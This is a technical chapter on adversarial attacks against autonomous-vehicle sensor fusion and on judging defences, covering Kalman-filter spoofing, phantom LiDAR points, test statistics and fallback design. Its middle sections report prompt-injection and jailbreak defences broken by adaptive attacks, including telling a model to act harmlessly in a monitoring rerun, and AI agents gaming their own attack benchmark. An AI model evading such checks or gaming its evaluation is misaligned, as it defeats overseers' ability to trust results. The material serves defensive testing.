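Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of fooling each of two sensors, independently. If the system accepts a detection from either sensor, an attack that hides a real object has to fool both, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. An attack that makes a false object appear has to fool only one, which happens 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of the time. If the system requires both sensors to agree, the hiding attack succeeds 36% of the time and the appearing attack 4%.

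The difference is sharper when an attacker can reach only one of the two sensors. The "either" rule then stops every hiding attack but still lets 20% of appearing attacks succeed, and the "both" rule does the reverse.

A system can apply different rules to different actions. A car might slow gently if either sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard only if both do. With the figures above, a phantom would slow the car 36% of the time but cause hard braking only 4% of the time. If only one sensor detects a real pedestrian, the car uses up braking distance while slowing gently, so it has to start slowing early enough to leave room for a full stop.

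### Waiting for a weak moment

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on fused positioning. The researchers attacked the positioning software in Baidu's Apollo, which uses a Kalman filter to predict the car's position from its motion sensors, then corrects the prediction with satellite positions and with LiDAR scans matched to a map. Fusion stopped most of the attacks. Even when the researchers searched for the largest error that false satellite signals could cause, 71% of the results were below 50 centimetres. Pushing a car off the road takes an error of more than 90 centimetres, and pushing it into the opposite lane takes 2.4 metres.

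A few attacks moved the position by more than 2 metres, all of them at moments when the filter was unsure of its own estimate. In one dimension, the filter moves its estimate towards each new measurement by the fraction

K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. It can reject a measurement as an outlier if its squared distance from the prediction is more than 3.84 × (P + R). The table compares two invented cases. The uncertainties are standard deviations, the square roots of P and R.

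| | Confident filter | Unsure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the prediction | 5 cm | 30 cm |
| Uncertainty of the satellite position | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Largest false offset that the filter accepts | 22 cm | 62 cm |
| Fraction K | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Resulting error in the estimate | 4 cm | 56 cm |

After the large error, the filter's high uncertainty drops because it has just accepted a precise measurement. It now accepts a LiDAR position with the same 10-centimetre uncertainty only if that position lies within 27 centimetres of the estimate. The true position is 56 centimetres away, so the filter rejects LiDAR, the only correct sensor. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect, and found that the error can then grow exponentially.

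An attacker cannot create these moments but can follow the car and wait for one. On six recorded drives, with two minutes for each attempt and the best settings for each drive, the attack reached the off-road distance at least 97% of the time and the wrong-way distance at least 91.3%. With settings worked out in advance, the rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. The tests did not steer a real car, and they assumed that the attacker could track the car precisely and control its satellite position reading.

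The 71% figure applies to an attack that begins at a random moment, and the 97% figure to one that can wait. A defender can monitor how often the filter rejects each source. One rejected LiDAR position is normal, but a long run of rejections while the satellite position drifts away is a reason to distrust the satellites. A camera that reads lane markings can provide a separate warning.

### False points behind a real car

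Fusion can also stop simple attacks on object detection. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated false LiDAR points placed without regard to the camera image. These attacks generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four detectors that combined camera and LiDAR data. The fourth, EPNET, was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

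The researchers then exploited the fact that a single camera can't measure distance directly. Anything along the line of sight to a real car could match the car's outline in the image. If an attacker places false LiDAR points on that line, in front of the car or behind it, the data from the two sensors appear consistent. In one example, the real car returned 238 LiDAR points from 25 metres away. Adding 20 randomly scattered false points, centred 7 metres behind it, made the detector report the car at the false distance.

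In more than 75 million simulated attacks, nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away was vulnerable to an appearing attack on each of the seven detectors tested. At 35 metres, the researchers could hide half of the cars from every detector except EPNET. These figures count a car as vulnerable if at least one combination of point count and distance worked. A real attacker would not know in advance which combination works, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

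Hallyburton and colleagues also used a real laser to place points at chosen distances behind a car, but they did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the laser and the target car moving. Their LiDAR lacked the random timing found in newer models, which makes false points harder to place.

A sensor that measures distance independently, such as radar, would expose a falsified distance. Software can also check whether an object's size is plausible. A car 1.8 metres wide at 25 metres has the same width in the image as an object 2.3 metres wide at 32 metres, and 2.3 metres is implausibly wide for an ordinary car. Shifting the car's apparent distance by only 1 or 2 metres would pass this check.

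### One object, two sensors

An attacker can also fool two sensors with one physical object, because an object's shape affects both the camera image and the LiDAR points, whereas a sticker changes only the image. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered the shapes of ordinary objects, including a traffic cone that ended up slightly worn or broken in appearance, until detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data missed them. The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time on recorded road scenes against the fusion software from Apollo and Autoware.ai.

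The team had full knowledge of the software. Objects designed for one fusion method fooled another about 75% of the time, so keeping the software secret would have helped only a little. A real LiDAR missed the 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up the object evaded both camera and LiDAR at 85% to 90% of positions. In a simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The team did not test the object with a full-sized car driving under software control.

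The camera and LiDAR both worked correctly here and recorded the object's true shape. The error came from the learned models, so neither signal authentication nor a second camera and LiDAR of the same kind would have helped.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026), Khan and Hasan simulated an attacker who creates a false image and matching LiDAR points at the same time, but they built no hardware for the attack. They inserted cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded scenes, and the detector reported 342 of them, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

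This result is weak evidence about fusion. Khan and Hasan describe their system as early fusion, which merges raw data or features before detection, but they used the PointPillars detector, which Hallyburton and colleagues classify as LiDAR-only. Khan and Hasan also did not test the false points without the false image. The detector might have reported most of the phantoms from the LiDAR points alone.

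Regardless of the experiment, a rule that requires two sensors to agree cannot reject a phantom object that both detect. It is still unclear whether anyone can produce such a phantom on a road. The false image and the false LiDAR points have to match in position and fall within the same fusion cycle. If each LiDAR scan takes 100 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres during one scan.

### Checking position against movement

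A drone's motion sensors can help reveal a false position. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a study at East Texas A&M University that looked for spoofing without any GPS-related data. The researchers used records of 96 real drone flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing, and kept 22 whole flights for testing. If flights were split between training and testing, a model could score well by recognising the flight, because neighbouring moments of one flight are so alike.

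Among eight models compared, the best results came from those already trained on other time-series data. With only ten consecutive readings, one of these, Chronos, scored 97.5% on a measure that combines the share of abnormal sequences caught with the share of alerts that are correct.

A detector with that score could still produce mostly false alerts in daily use, where spoofing is rare. If it catches 97.5% of spoofed sequences and wrongly flags 2.5% of normal ones, and one sequence in 1,000 is spoofed, only about one alert in 27 is correct. An operator could require several alerts in a row, but errors within one flight are probably correlated, which would make this less effective. The models did not receive the reported position as input, so they presumably detected the drone's reaction to it. A slow drift that causes only gentle corrections may therefore be harder to catch. The study used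 recordings, and a next step is to run the check in flight.

### Checking one vehicle against another

A car can check its sensor data against data from other vehicles, which an attacker targeting only that car does not control. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that neighbouring cars share their LiDAR scans. Each car works out which areas contain an obstacle or lie hidden behind one, then compares them with its neighbours' scans. If a neighbour's laser beams pass through a supposed obstacle, the obstacle is probably false. If a neighbour detects an object where the car detects none, an attacker may have hidden it. In a driving simulator, the method correctly identified each type of attack.

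The method assumes that the attacker can spoof only one LiDAR at a time and that a neighbouring car has a clear view of the area, so it cannot help a car alone on a road. Sharing scans also gives attackers another feed to falsify. If two cars disagree, the system cannot tell which report is false, as with two altimeters, and it needs a third car to outvote the false one. Three cars controlled by one attacker, or three identities faked by one radio, do not provide independent reports and should be counted as one source.

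### Choosing how to fuse

Early fusion can combine weak evidence from several sensors before deciding whether an object is there. But it needs precise calibration, and it can be hard to tell which sensor caused a detection. Late fusion draws a separate conclusion from each sensor's data and then merges the conclusions, so disagreements are visible. Cao and colleagues note that fixed rules for merging are easier to inspect than a learned network and can include explicit safety limits. Khan, Islam and Hasan warn that late fusion is vulnerable to attacks that deceive each sensor separately.

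The experiments do not show that either design is safe. The points behind real cars misled both, and the altered cone fooled systems that merge by fixed rules. A reasonable compromise is to use early fusion for the main detector and keep a separate conclusion from each sensor as a check. A log of these conclusions also helps investigators after an incident.

A sensor should overrule another only on what it measures better. LiDAR or radar should take priority over a single camera on distance, but only the camera can read a sign. No source should be able to exclude the others indefinitely, the way the satellite position did in the take-over attack.

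Allowing a check to delete objects is especially risky. The CARLO defence described in the previous section rejects a detected car if too many laser beams seem to pass through it. Hallyburton and colleagues placed random false points behind real cars so that beams seemed to pass through them, and CARLO rejected more than 40% of cars 50 metres away. When an object fails a check, the vehicle should therefore keep it in the planner's data and slow down or gather more evidence.

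Every system should also keep one simple check outside the fusion software. In a car, this could be a short-range radar with its own processor and power supply that brakes for anything solid in the car's path. It should be able to slow the car but not steer it or speed it up, which limits what an attacker gains by fooling it. A bank could set a fixed daily limit on each card that no fraud score can raise. The check is only a backup and can fail. Cao and colleagues cite a test in which automatic emergency braking in popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time.

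The check has to be placed close to the final action. A radar check that feeds the same fused estimate as the other sensors loses its independence, because the fusion software can reject its report. The designer should connect the radar check directly to the brakes, after the planner.

A tester can measure how independent the sensors are by feeding false values to the finished system in a simulator, first to one sensor at a time and then to each pair. Six sensors require 6 single tests and 15 pair tests. The false values for a pair should agree, because an attacker would make them agree. Pairs that cause a wrong action without an alarm need protection first, starting with those that a single attacker can reach from one place.

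## Judging a defence and planning for failed checks

A defence tested only against weak attacks can look as good in a test report as one that works. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, helps to tell them apart. Researchers have run such attacks on published defences for almost ten years, and most of those defences failed.

### Defences that passed their own tests

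In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten image detectors mentioned earlier against three attackers. One did not know a detector existed, one knew everything about it, and one knew how the defender had trained it but did not have the trained detector. One detector for handwritten digits caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's images. The fully informed attacker got past it every time, and had to alter the images only about 10% more than without a detector.

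*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, and the paper's attacks got past six of these completely and one partly.

Rounding shows how such a defence fails. Suppose a system rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth before classifying an image. Changing a value from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack gets nowhere. But rounding barely changes the picture. The attacker can therefore run the real defence to get its output, and ignore the rounding only when calculating the gradient. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, the attacker uses

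gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still finds an adversarial example.

The 2018 study also lists signs that a test attack is too weak to prove anything:

- an attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many
- a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses
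- a much larger permitted change does not raise the success rate
- the attack falls short of 100% even with no limit on the change

The last sign is the easiest to check. An attacker with no limit on changes to the input could replace the stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign, so an unlimited attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time is faulty.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain why the inventors' own adaptive tests had missed the flaws in thirteen newer defences. Many inventors had reused an attack that beat some earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues worked in roughly this order:

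1. Read the paper and the code, and write down reasons why the defence might fail.
2. Find the one or two parts on which the defence depends.
3. Choose a quantity for the attack to maximise, such that a higher value always means a stronger attack.
4. Start with the simplest attack on the whole defence, and add complexity only if it fails.
5. Try other search methods, including black-box ones, and revise the list of reasons after each result.

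The researchers' attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and the researchers concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks.

### Twelve more in 2025

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on twelve defences for language models. Some guard against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model break its rules. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

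One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task. Fixed attacks succeeded against it about 1% of the time, but a search adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the task a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. An attacker who did not know about this check succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker who knew about it instructed the model to act harmlessly in the second run and succeeded 95% of the time.

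Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. An automated test that finds no successful attack is therefore not enough to accept a defence.

The study assumed attackers with a lot of computing power, so it shows that the defences can be broken but gives little indication of the resources an attack needs. It also covers only language models, so its results are not direct evidence about checks such as a LiDAR density check, although image defences had failed in the same way.

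### Attacks built by AI agents

The 2020 conclusion about automation no longer holds, although the best result in March 2025 was still modest. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the papers and code of published image defences. The best agent had a success rate of 21% on 51 real implementations, and another agent reached 75% on 24 versions simplified for teaching.

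A year later, *Claudini* (2026) described agents that write new attack algorithms. The agents had more than 30 earlier methods to draw on and a test program with a fixed computing budget. Their best algorithm, developed on unrelated models, succeeded every time against a large model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The agents mostly recombined known ideas, and their algorithms need access to the target model's weights.

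The agents also gamed the test. In one run, an agent made the attack text longer than the limit and searched for random seeds that happened to give good results. Its score improved on the cases it practised on but not on those it could not see. A tester who uses agents should therefore keep some cases hidden from them for the final measurement.

Automated attacks can work with far less information. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write prompt injections and try again for a few rounds, seeing only whether each one worked. The PIGuard filter had blocked every fixed attack on one agent, but it let through 28% of the language model's attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, where the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score, the figure was 71%. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much a result depends on the attacker's access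 and budget.

Some defences that restrict what an agent may do, instead of recognising malicious text, resisted attacks better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attacks on one of them succeeded 4.2% of the time before they were adapted to the defence and 2.6% after. This drop is a reason for caution, because an adaptive attacker can always fall back on the original attack. The difference must come from chance (there were only three runs) or from a weak adaptive attack.

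### Cheaper attacks and cheaper tests

If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a working attack costs c / p on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialist charges €10,000 for two weeks' work and succeeds half the time. A working attack then costs €20,000. If an automated run costs €50 and succeeds 2% of the time, a working attack costs €2,500, and a fraud worth €5,000 becomes profitable. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same argument about hacking in general, that attackers can run many agents at once and accept that most fail.

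Testing becomes cheaper too. The defender in this example can buy 200 runs for €10,000 and, if the runs are independent, has a 98% chance of finding at least one working attack. The defender can also give the agents the model's weights and switch off the alarms. But even after finding a weakness, a car maker may need months to fix it in every vehicle.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found that robustness can fall as well as rise from one version of a model to the next, so a tester can't assume that an earlier result still holds after an update. The test attack is cheap enough to repeat for every release.

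A defence that someone can break may still be worth having. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people and algorithms still consistently get past the safeguards of leading AI systems, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes. For a bank, it is enough to make an attack cost more than a thief can earn from it, but this is not enough against an attacker who wants to cause a crash and does not care about profit.

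### What a test report should state

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. The table lists the information a buyer needs, using an invented test of a defence against stickers on stop signs as an example.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What the attacker knew about the model and the defence | Full access to both |
| Budget | Queries, computing, people, time and the feedback received | 10,000 queries, two specialists for ten days |
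| Result | Wrong actions by the whole system, with model errors listed separately | Car crossed the line in 2 of 30 approaches |
| Timing | Whether the attack succeeded before the first alarm | Yes in 1 of the 2 |
| Benign performance | Errors and false alarms without an attack, with and without the defence | Missed signs rose from 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval and the number of independent runs | 2 of 30 means 0.8% to 22% |
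| Version | Sensor, model and software | All three, by number |

Testing a defence against more than one kind of attacker helps. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) used one attacker who does not know the defence, one who gets up to ten rounds of feedback, and one who reuses web pages designed to fool a different agent. The ranking of defences can also depend on how much the attacker is allowed to change the input. When *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranked image defences across a range of change sizes instead of at a single size, 17 of them moved by at least five places on one set of images.

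Results for the whole system can contradict results for the model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* examined a published improvement to an attack that seemed to raise its success rate by more than 20 percentage points. The gain fell to 1 point once the calculation included the car's memory for signs.

Performance on benign inputs belongs in the same report as attack results, because a filter that blocks everything stops every attack but makes the system useless. Ma and colleagues found that most of the ten defences they tested either made the agent much less useful or left it insecure.

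### No successes in 30 runs

In the camera test plan, 30 failed runs left the tester 95% confident only that the attack works less than about 10% of the time. To get that limit, let p be the true success rate. The probability of 30 failures is then (1 − p)³⁰, and setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit for n failed runs is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 failed runs in a row, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the attack succeeds once in 30 runs, the limit rises to about 15%.

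These figures assume independent runs. If a tester makes m runs in each session, and r is the correlation between runs in the same session, then n runs are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Thirty runs in three sessions of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 5.5. The limit then rises from 10% to about 42%.

The rule also covers only the attack the tester ran. Even if one sticker fails three thousand times, a different one could still succeed at any rate, and a real attacker can choose which to use. A wide first stage, as in the camera test plan, is therefore as important as the repeated runs.

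### Ninety-nine true alarms among 100,000

A detector that looks accurate in a test can be unusable in service. Suppose a payment network handles 10 million payments a day, 100 of which are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other payments. Each day it raises

0.99 × 100 = 99 true alarms, and 0.01 × 9,999,900 = 99,999 false ones.

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 1,000 investigators working eight hours a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the network would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.001%.

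A second check on the flagged payments helps. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 98 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain. In practice, the same unusual but legitimate payments tend to fail both checks, so more false alarms remain.

The response can also be cheap enough to tolerate false alarms. If q is the share of alarms that are real, M the loss from an attack that gets through and F the cost of responding to a false alarm, a response that always prevents the loss is worthwhile when

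q × M > (1 − q) × F.

With the first detector alone, M has to be about 1,010 times F. If a message asking the customer to confirm a payment costs €0.10, including the nuisance to the customer, sending it is worthwhile for any fraud above €101. If refusing the payment costs €5 in lost business, it is worthwhile only for frauds above about €5,050.

### What to do when a check fails

A fallback is what a system does when it stops relying on its inputs. Every fallback depends on something set up in advance, and most give an attacker a new opportunity.

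| Response | What it needs | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sensor | Other evidence about the same quantity | Make the system reject its only correct sensor |
| Slow down | Room to brake and a way to gather more evidence | Repeat the alarm to hold up traffic |
| Stop | A safe place to stop | Strand the vehicle |
| Ask a person | Enough staff for the busiest moment | Set off many alarms at once |
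| Cut off an account | Evidence that the account holder is responsible | Fail checks on purpose in someone else's name |

Stopping after a failed check is a poor default for a car in a motorway lane and impossible for an aircraft in flight. A bank that blocks a card after three refusals lets anyone with the card number block it. It could instead block the device or merchant that the refused payments came from and leave the cardholder's other payments alone.

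People can also become the bottleneck. Suppose a driverless taxi company has ten remote staff who each need two minutes per request, so together they answer five a minute. If 200 cars request help at once, the last waits 40 minutes. A similar backlog occurred without an attacker in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo reported that its cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation, which delayed the replies. Some cars blocked junctions while they waited.

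### When the alarm is the attack

An attacker who can set off the alarm can trigger the fallback, and so stop the service without fooling the model. Protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless cars this way by placing traffic cones on their hoods. A more sensitive check makes this attack easier, which is a reason to design the check and the response together.

The table compares four responses for an invented fleet of 500 cars.

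| Response to one alarm | Car-minutes lost if it is false | If the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Drive at half speed for two minutes | 1 | The car may still reach the danger |
| Pull over and check again every two minutes | 2 | The car waits for as long as the check fails |
| Stop until staff arrive after 40 minutes | 40 | A person examines the car |
| Stop the whole fleet for 40 minutes | 20,000 | No car is exposed |

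In the third design, an attacker can cause 40 minutes of disruption with a moment's work. In the second, the attacker has to maintain the false signal to keep the car stopped, which takes effort and increases the risk of getting caught. The second design therefore suits most single alarms, provided the car can pull over safely.

Stopping the whole fleet is justified if one attack works on every car, but a single alarm should never be enough to trigger a stop. The company could require alarms from several unrelated cars in different places and a decision by a person. It could also stop only the cars in the affected area. An attacker with several transmitters might still set off enough alarms to meet the first requirement, so the company should decide in advance how it will restart the fleet.

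### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have tested automatic stops during real market falls. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic check paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Under the present US rules, the whole stock market pauses for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, pauses again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. In March 2020 the index triggered the 7% halt on four days but never reached the 13% threshold.

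China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% move and closure for the day after a 7% move. The market reached both limits on the first day. Three days later it closed less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that night. A common explanation is that traders sold early because they feared being locked in, which pushed prices towards the limit. China's two limits were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the United States. The markets differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the narrower gap caused the failure. No one knows what would have happened in March 2020 without the US halts, either.

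The US rule makes a market-wide halt hard to trigger. The false report of explosions at the White House in 2013 moved the S&P 500 by only about 1%. A much smaller disturbance can halt one thinly traded share, though that stops far less trading.

Halting one part of a system can still disrupt other parts. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Some funds became hard to price because the shares they held were not trading. Someone designing a fallback for a vehicle or a bank should work out what else depends on the part that stops.

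### What the rules require now

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the most direct legal requirement for this kind of protection, but it does not apply yet. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and tampered pre-trained components. They may use backup or fail-safe plans for robustness.

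According to the European Commission's timeline, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products in Annex I. The law firm Cooley says the rules were delayed mainly because technical standards were not ready. It also describes a grace rule that lets a provider who lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the deadline keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly.

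Many systems in this field fall outside Article 15. Annex III covers credit scoring but excludes AI that detects financial fraud. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, so they are listed in a part of Annex I to which Article 15 does not apply directly.

For the systems it covers, the article sets no maximum attack success rate and does not require an adaptive test. It leaves those decisions to judgement, though it asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions.

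The EU has enforced UN Regulation 155 on car cybersecurity for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use it. A manufacturer must run a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each vehicle type, test the vehicle's protections, monitor for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. The regulation lists false satellite positioning messages among the threats. It requires sufficient testing but sets no pass mark.

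Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021, to show that they meet the regulation. Under the standard, a manufacturer lists what needs protection, describes the possible attack paths, rates how feasible and harmful each one is, and decides what to do about it. The standard doesn't prescribe any particular defence. A manufacturer could follow every step and still leave a sensor exposed because it rated an attack as too difficult. The buyer should therefore ask when the manufacturer last reviewed that rating and whether it considered automated attacks.

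### Acceptance checklist

A buyer should not accept a system if any of these answers is missing. Whether a weak answer is acceptable depends on the harm that could result.

1. The supplier has traced each kind of false input to a harmful action, and has named the condition that blocks every path it set aside.
2. It has estimated how many queries an outsider needs to find a trigger, and how many an outsider can send. If the product is on sale, it assumes no limit.
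3. People who did not build the defence have attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. They used automated search, their own ideas and crude methods such as tape.
4. The test attacks show none of the signs of weakness. With no limit on the change, they succeed every time.
5. Results count wrong actions by the whole system and come with confidence intervals and harmless controls.
6. The supplier reports errors and false alarms at the expected volume of real traffic, and there are enough staff to handle the alarms.
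7. Tests with matching false values in each pair of sensors have shown which pairs can cause a wrong action without an alarm.
8. The supplier can state where the training data and any downloaded models came from, and tests each retrained version on trusted cases.
9. Any certificate names the kind and size of change it covers.
10. Every alarm has a defined response, a time limit and a way back to normal operation. Testers have raised alarms on purpose, one at a time and many at once.
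11. No single input, sensor or account can stop the whole service.
12. The report names the versions tested, the changes that require a new test and the time needed to deliver a fix.
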